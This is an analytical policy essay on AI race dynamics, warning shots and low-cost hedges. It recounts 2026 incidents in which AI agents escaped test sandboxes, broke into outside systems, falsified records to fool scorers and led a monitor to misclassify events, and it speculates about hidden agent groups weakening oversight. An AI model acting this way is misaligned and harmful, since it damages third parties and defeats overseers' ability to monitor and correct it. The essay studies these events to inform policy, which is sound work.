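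Restraint may also be easier before a race begins. Tan cites 2025 work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that two players can both keep to safe development if the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first.

### What coordination would have to change

In Tan's model, a voluntary agreement to pause doesn't change the payoffs, so each player still gains by breaking it. One remedy is to share the prize. In the example with D = 200, the player who comes second would need to receive about 44 percent of it. Players would then race only if the prize exceeded 112.5, the point at which deployment starts to benefit them jointly. A treaty would have to make the promise to share credible to a country that expects its rival to become far more powerful.

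Another remedy is to make the leader liable for harm. Raising the threshold to 112.5 would require the leader to owe a further 400 after a catastrophe. This is twice what each player loses, because a player who deploys also harms the other. Nobody could collect this debt after a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed everyone, so Tan suggests that developers put up money in advance, for example in escrow accounts.

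*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) responds to Tan with a voluntary scheme that uses the surplus from the race to fund faster safety research. In the example, raising the chance of a safe system from 80 to 95 percent would lower the prize at which deployment becomes worthwhile from 62.5 to about 21. Players would still race once the prize exceeded 10.5, so faster research would narrow the dangerous range but not eliminate it.

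Inspections could help by showing the leader that its rival is far behind, which makes a pause safe as long as that remains true. Near the end of the race, however, a player who learns from an inspection that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. An early pause is therefore easier to keep than a late one, and Bostrom's pause would come when the temptation to break it is strongest.

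## Whether expected warning shots justify waiting

An early pause is easier to keep than a late one but harder to justify, because nothing has gone wrong yet. A government may therefore prefer to wait for a warning shot, a limited failure that reveals the larger danger in time to act on it. Waiting makes sense only if such a warning is likely enough to come and to change the outcome.

### What a warning has to do

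If the danger is real, a warning helps only if three things happen:

- A limited failure comes before the larger harm.
- People who have the power to act recognise what it means.
- They respond in time to reduce the larger harm.

Call the probabilities of these steps a, r and s, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of a usable warning in a dangerous world is then

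u = a × r × s.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the danger is real with probability 0.1 and would cause a loss of 1,000. A precaution would halve that loss. It costs 20 now, or 30 after a warning because it has to be rushed. If the danger is not real, a false alarm still occurs with probability 0.1, and the government then spends 30 on a precaution it didn't need.

Acting now costs 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 70. A government that waits in a dangerous world pays 30 + 500 = 530 if it gets a usable warning and 1,000 if it doesn't. Including false alarms, the expected cost of waiting is

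0.1 × [530u + 1,000(1 − u)] + 0.9 × 0.1 × 30 = 102.7 − 47u.

Waiting is cheaper only if u exceeds 32.7/47, or about 0.70.

That standard is demanding because u is the product of the chances of each step. If each step has a 90 percent chance, u is 0.73 and waiting is only slightly better than acting now, at a cost of 68.4. If each has an 80 percent chance, u is 0.51 and waiting costs 78.6. The government also has more to lose than to gain by waiting, which saves 14.3 compared with acting now if a usable warning is certain but costs 32.7 more if one is impossible.

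The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if u exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 102.7 − 47u | 0.70 |
| The danger has a probability of 0.05 | 45 | 52.9 − 23.5u | 0.33 |
| After a warning, the precaution prevents 90 percent of the loss | 70 | 102.7 − 87u | 0.38 |
| After a warning, the precaution prevents 25 percent of the loss | 70 | 102.7 − 22u | Never |
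| False alarms have a probability of 0.5 | 70 | 113.5 − 47u | 0.93 |

Waiting is much better if the failure teaches engineers what to fix, so that the later precaution prevents 90 percent of the loss. Even if each step has only an 80 percent chance, waiting costs 58.2, well below 70. This is the best argument for waiting, since a precaution designed before any failure may address the wrong problem. But if the warning comes so late that the precaution prevents only a quarter of the loss, the government should act now even if the warning is certain to come.

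The three probabilities also depend on the size of the failure. A small failure may come early enough to be useful, but people can easily dismiss it. A large one is hard to ignore, but it does more damage and may leave less time to respond.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

At least one engineer in the nuclear industry understood a warning 13 months before a serious accident, but the response still failed. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power plant in Ohio. The operators misread the problem and turned off the emergency cooling. They discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor suffered no serious damage because it was running at only 9 percent of full power.

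In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances. The engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, while the reactor was running near full power. The operators again cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

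The presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, documented these events in October 1979. In terms of the example, a and r had both been met, at least for one engineer, but s had not. Three Mile Island then became a warning itself. The accident released little radiation, and before the end of 1979 American power companies had founded an institute to set operating standards and check compliance with them.

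We can't estimate a probability for s from one case, especially one that is famous because the response failed. But this case does show that a near miss can leave practice unchanged until something worse happens. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation and healthcare try to avoid this by collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

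At OpenAI, a similar sequence took about two months in 2026. The company was training and testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. It meant many of them to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
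- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents got online again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
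- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
- **19 and 20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents had probably done it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its role.

The first sign came more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. One team had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know about it or understand its significance.

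For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the software that scored their work. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale.

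The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. Evidence from outside the company therefore supports the account of what the agents did, but what staff knew beforehand is reported only by OpenAI.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. OpenAI was testing the agents without the safeguards it uses in public products, which it gives as a reason not to generalise too far from the incident. In later tests, the software and instructions around ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about a developer's internal tests or open models, which anyone can run without such safeguards.

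### How long other failures stayed hidden

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In one case, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

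The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing transcripts for METR.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government 12 weeks later, in an email to a department's general address, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The agent reached no personal data. The government closed the portal and opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that a taskforce will also examine whether existing laws are adequate. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

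*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by 16 October. Most dated from May and June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. The next table compares some of these delays.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When others learned of it | Delay from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
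| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | About 10 days |
| OpenAI agents take over a German coding wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before confirming it | Early September | About 16 weeks |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI model spends from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October | About 16 weeks |
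| Claude models access three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 to 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Claude model accesses another real system | January | August | By September | About eight months |

Open models catch up with closed ones within months, so other people may already be running models with the same abilities by the time they hear about the failures that stayed hidden longest.

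### Evidence that small failures bring a response

Once the companies understood what had happened, they acted within days. OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the model that had driven the attack and delayed some of its training runs. Forlini reports that OpenAI later blocked live internet access during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to cover all of both. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

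Disclosure by one company also helped expose failures at others. Anthropic found its first three cases within three days of OpenAI's announcement, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also admitted its models had hacked real systems during testing.

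Some politicians and officials reacted just as quickly. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, American lawmakers from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the risks a day later. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

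OpenAI's disclosures may be getting faster too. In September it introduced a framework for reporting such incidents, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under it. OpenAI disclosed one incident from 6 October within ten days. A single recent case is weak evidence of a trend, however, because the count excludes any October incidents that OpenAI has not yet found.

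The companies also learned things from the failures that their earlier tests had not shown. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it has since added one. In a simulated version of its most worrying incident, the original model, Claude Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models' rate is still far too high, and Anthropic doubts how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. But this kind of learning makes waiting attractive in the example, because later precautions can address a known fault.

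### Evidence that responses lag or make failures seem normal

There were warnings before the Hugging Face attack. In May, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 cases from public sources, mostly Anthropic documents. Reports of these failures were public before July, and the developers continued testing.

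Developers can also stay silent about an incident because it resembles earlier ones. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over the German wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had revealed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's later explanation that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". If developers don't disclose incidents that resemble earlier ones, the public hears less about each new case as a failure becomes more common, although a rising number of similar failures would itself be a warning.

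In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may continue the same work, so the change alone does not show that OpenAI took these risks less seriously.

People can notice a failure and still misjudge it. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but by September it had concluded that misalignment was involved. Its models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks. One type of monitoring software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Misleading evidence can therefore lower r even when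 a company records every step of a failure.

Political responses take longer to produce results. A proposed law does not reduce risk until lawmakers pass it and officials enforce it. On 2 September, a member of the US Congress complained to OpenAI that it had still not released the logs he requested on 10 August (Casar, 2026). American voters could not respond at a national election until November, more than three months after the disclosure. They were also voting on many other issues, so the result could not show how they judged one incident.

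Some people may discount the companies' warnings because the companies could benefit from them. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what the companies have to gain as they try to shape how governments control AI. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies less to the break-ins, because Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did and the Australian government confirmed the breach of its portal.

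People who agree that a failure is a warning may still disagree about how to respond. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, who has long warned of human extinction from AI and wants global cooperation to stop making models smarter. It also quotes Zahra Timsah, the head of an AI governance company, who expects pressure for more testing and better containment before release. Months of argument between these positions could use up the time a warning provides.

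The two sets of evidence concern different parts of the problem. Companies quickly repaired the systems that had failed, especially once outsiders knew. They were much slower to find failures that nobody outside had noticed. In the example, however, s is the chance of a response that halves the loss from the larger danger. Blocking internet access during tests would do that only if the larger danger would begin in such a test. The events of 2026 therefore support a high s for repairs to testing, but they provide little evidence about s for costly measures that would slow a whole industry.

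### Whether the next warning will be as clear

Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, doubts the world will get another warning this clear in time. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares the July attack with cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. By July, hundreds of agents were working together on long projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. She felt the incident was more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

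Her argument about future warnings depends on concealment. The July agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. More capable agents could hide better, and companies could cover up the problems they find. She expects that within about six months of August 2026, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. If later models joined that group and weakened the company's monitoring, outsiders might see nothing until it was too late.

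The comparison with a takeover is a personal judgement, and it isn't clear how anyone would measure the attack's distance from one. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents, all of which developers can try to change. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks. If so, their motive would be less sinister, but a hidden failure would be no easier to detect.

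Concealment can make waiting a mistake however fast people respond. If a and r are both 0.9, waiting is better than acting now in the original example when s is above 0.86. If concealment lowers r to 0.5, u is at most 0.45, even if every recognised warning brings a response in time. Waiting then costs at least 81.6, and acting now costs 70.

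## Low-cost AI measures that keep later choices open

In the warning-shot example, the government could either pay for the whole precaution now or wait for a warning. It could also spend money on making a usable warning more likely. Acting now costs 70 and waiting costs 102.7 − 47u, where u is the chance of a usable warning. If u is 0.5, waiting costs 79.2 and the government should act now. If a rule requiring companies to report failures would raise u to 0.8, waiting would cost 65.1, which is 4.9 less than acting now, so the rule is worth adopting if it costs less than 4.9. A government that had already decided to wait should pay up to 14.1 for the rule, because that is how much it lowers the cost of waiting.

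Such a rule plays the same part as the brace on the oak or the modest carbon tax in the climate models. Four questions help to find other hedges for AI:

- **Sunk cost:** How much money could nobody recover if the danger proved small?
- **Information:** What would the measure reveal about the danger?
- **Time saved:** If strong action becomes necessary, how much sooner could it take effect?
- **Reversal:** How easily could people drop the measure?

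The answers in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | Sunk cost | Information gained | Time saved later | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Staff time | High | Some, because officials already know what has failed | Easy |
| Outside testing | Fees and staff time | High, unless developers train for the tests | Trained testers are already at work | Easy |
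| Safety research | Salaries and computing time | High | Possibly the most, since money cannot always speed it up later | Easy, because staff and chips can do other work |
| Security of model weights | Equipment and slower work | Little | Keeps withdrawal possible | Easy to relax |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters, with a way to halt training | Equipment and inspectors | Moderate | A great deal, because nobody can enforce a limit without it | Fairly easy, though officials may want to keep the power |
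| Staged release | Delayed sales | High for misuse | The developer can still withdraw the model | Easy until the weights are public |
| Commitments with triggers | Little before the trigger | Moderate, because someone has to measure capabilities | A plan is ready | Often too easy |

Most of these measures have running costs that a company or government can stop paying if it learns that the risk from AI is lower than feared. Pindyck's argument for delay depended on the government paying an unrecoverable cost all at once, so it applies only weakly here.

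### Reporting, testing and research

Governments had adopted few of these measures by early 2025. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) checked Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States for 15 kinds of rule that would produce evidence about AI. The table gives their results for five of these kinds of rule, as of February 2025.

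| Requirement for developers | In force or enacted | Partly enacted | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | EU | None | Brazil |
| Have outsiders assess risks | None | China, EU, South Korea | None |
| Document security measures | EU | China | None |
| Document computing power used | None | EU | United States (in part) |
| Document shutdown procedures | None | EU | Brazil |

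Much of the progress since then has been voluntary. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues. This addresses one cause of the Hugging Face attack, which was that early signs did not alert OpenAI's leaders. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the access of an employee, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei adds that a White House accord has encouraged similar measures across the industry, and that the American government has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

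A related measure is to use other AI systems to monitor models during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models this way takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run them, and it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Even if a company monitored everything it ran, the extra computing would be manageable in a fast-growing industry. In Gan's scenario, where computing power quadruples every year, about seven weeks of growth would supply it.

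The price of safety research is less clear. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved many researchers and much computing power to alignment and monitoring. This mainly meant giving up the other work those people and chips would have done. If the danger proves small, they can return to that work, but a company that starts late may be unable to make up the missing years of research, however much it spends.

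### Keeping the ability to stop

Tighter security for model weights does little to show how dangerous AI is, but it helps a company keep control of who can use its models, which its other options depend on. The company can relax its security in a day, but it can never be sure of recovering stolen weights. Stricter controls also slow researchers down, which is a drawback if the danger turns out to be small.

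Monitoring large computing clusters would let officials see who is training very large models. In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies signed an open letter arguing that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). The letter asked for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the company's chief executive and several co-founders signed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

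Building those tools is a much smaller commitment than using them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous AI research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties do not trust each other. A government that rejects such limits today could still fund verification tools, because if it waited until it decided that limits were necessary, it would need years to develop the tools.

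A shutdown procedure also has to work. In September 2026 an automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI, and a training run continued for two and a half hours after monitoring had flagged a breach, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Regular drills would expose such faults with only a short interruption. Casper and colleagues ask developers only to document their shutdown procedures, which would not show that the procedures work.

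### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives more people access to a model as evidence accumulates. A developer might begin with selected testers, then host the model for paying customers, and publish the weights last or not at all, because publication is the only step the developer cannot reverse.

In the earlier release example with a 20 percent chance of danger, publishing the weights at once was worth 6 and holding back was worth 8. Suppose that the developer could instead host the model in the first period for a benefit of 6, and publish the weights later if the model proved safe. If a dangerous model would do 5 of damage before the developer withdrew it, this plan is worth

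6 − 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13.

Hosting first is better than holding back if that early damage would be below 30. This assumes that hosting reveals the danger and that the developer then withdraws the model.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release in steps. *Real Option AI* (2025) models a firm that chooses between small, reversible updates and rarer, less reversible changes of direction, and finds that the firm does best with a separate trigger for each. The model also predicts that a firm publishes less just before a major release. If so, outsiders would get the least information when they most need it, which is a reason to set the timing of test reports by rule.

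Staging public access does not prevent harm that happens before release. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into outside systems did so during training and testing. To address such dangers, staging has to start inside the company, with limits on what a new model can access and what staff can use it for.

### The dispute over passing rules before the evidence

Both sides of the argument over AI bills appeal to evidence, but they worry about different irreversible steps. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Rinehart (2025) fears above all that poorly designed state laws could leave people worse off than no new law. A regulator that acts now gives up some of the flexibility it would keep by holding its authority in reserve, so a new rule has to be good enough to justify that loss.

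According to Rinehart, the government can still act on AI while it waits. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already relate to AI, and officials have consumer protection and product recall powers. Rinehart wants the federal government to deal with speculative risks, and argues that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

Casper and colleagues are more worried that harm will happen before anyone has the evidence to prevent it. They argue that the evidence will not arrive by itself, because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court might later see the records. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation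 for years.

The proposal by Casper and colleagues depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules are meant to reduce ignorance.

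Rinehart's argument is strongest against broad restrictions that would be hard to repeal, and weaker against reporting rules. An option to regulate later is worth more if the regulator will know more later, and existing powers don't guarantee that. Officials with the power to act on a breach could not have used it during the 12 weeks before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal. Rinehart also leaves out the options that disappear while a government waits, for example when a developer publishes a model's weights. The American order of June 2026 does support the claim that a government can move quickly without a new AI law, at least against a closed model.

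Even some critics of early regulation support collecting evidence. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026) warns that restrictions can preserve the uncertainty that justified them. Engineers may also build a rule into technical systems that outlast it. The essay nevertheless proposes an observatory that would collect reports of incidents and near misses and pass them directly to bodies that can quickly restrict a use. Rinehart's preference for detection is consistent with this proposal.

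The remaining objection is that reporting rules will grow into broader regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that restrictions would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. That is a good answer to anyone who fears the information itself, but it doesn't address the fixed cost of compliance, which burdens small developers more than large ones, or agencies' tendency to keep collecting reports that nobody reads.

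Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, apply option value to the design of a rule as well as its timing. They treat AI regulation as an investment with built-in options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Because the possible harm is so large, they favour caution, provided that officials monitor the results and are willing to reconsider their decisions. For instance, a reporting rule that expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it would address much of Rinehart's concern while producing the evidence that Casper and colleagues want.

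They also suggest breakeven analysis, which calculates how much good a rule must do to cover its cost. For example, if outside testing costs $200 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (both figures are invented), testing pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 50,000. Nobody could measure a change that small, but the calculation is still useful because a critic of the rule would have to argue that testing reduces the risk by less than that.

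### How long companies have waited

Two leading companies have delayed their own work, at a cost to themselves and without a law requiring it.

| Delay | Length | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | Two weeks from late July 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and signs of dangerous cyber skills in a coming model |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run of this training | Still on hold on 18 August | The same |
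| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models again | Announced by 25 September; OpenAI described resuming by 23 October | Another escape from a test environment, on 20 September |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | Better weight security and alignment |
| Anthropic waits before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | An experiment with a speed limit |

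OpenAI has confirmed the pauses. Its statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives the two reasons for the first pause, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a technical report in which OpenAI promised to fix the fault and test the system further before ending the second pause. The resumption date in the table comes from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

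Outsiders can't easily check such a pause. Some online commenters suspected that OpenAI was using safety to explain a disappointing training run. They offered no proof, but independent monitoring of computing clusters could have helped show whether they were right.

Anthropic changed its position within months. In August it saw no need to pause, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. The six-week November delay applies to pretraining, the first large stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than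 a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by January is unsatisfactory.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining may do little to postpone danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. That is between one and two hours for each day without pretraining. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

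A waiting period that applies to every model causes more delay than a one-time wait. The next table shows the group's median estimates of how far each waiting period would push back two milestones. Amodei proposes the longer period for a future law.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
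| 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These estimates come from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs. They also measure only the time gained, whereas Anthropic said it wanted to spend six weeks on security and alignment work before it had a more capable model to protect. Nobody outside the company can yet say what that work achieved.

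The commercial cost seems to have been modest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors would punish a short delay.

Critics who want a stop think these measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time for negotiations with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Whichever side is right, the 14-day wait is useful as a hedge because it gives Anthropic practice with a waiting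 period it could lengthen later.

### What happened at OpenAI's trigger

A company can commit in advance to what it will do if a model reaches some level of capability, called a trigger. This requires little of the company until then, and it should save time because the company has already chosen its response. But the company usually judges for itself whether the model has reached the trigger, and it can rewrite the commitment.

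OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, commits the company to putting safeguards in place during development, not only before release, if a model meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber skills. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that a coming model called Astra might meet that threshold. OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra, added safeguards that went beyond the framework, and planned to revise the framework with outside involvement.

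The company acted before it was certain that the model had crossed the line. It is much less clear that the trigger was the reason. The Hugging Face attack had happened a month earlier, and Sam Altman said that no single event was decisive. OpenAI already had monitoring tools that could have detected the attack, but it had not used them in that test because it had underestimated the system.

On 20 September, less than five weeks after OpenAI announced the new safeguards, an agent found a way to reach a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI stopped again, as its promise to keep safeguards ahead of capabilities required. The trigger slowed Astra, but by December OpenAI had made Astra models public, and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that its own tests supported the Critical rating.

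In 2025, several developers added safeguards against biological weapons and could still release their models on time. This was an easier test than a long and expensive stop, so it is weaker evidence of what a company will do when a trigger requires one. No developer has yet faced that choice in public.

Triggers also work only if someone recognises when they have been met. METR, for example, thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Lifland expects such judgements to remain contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.
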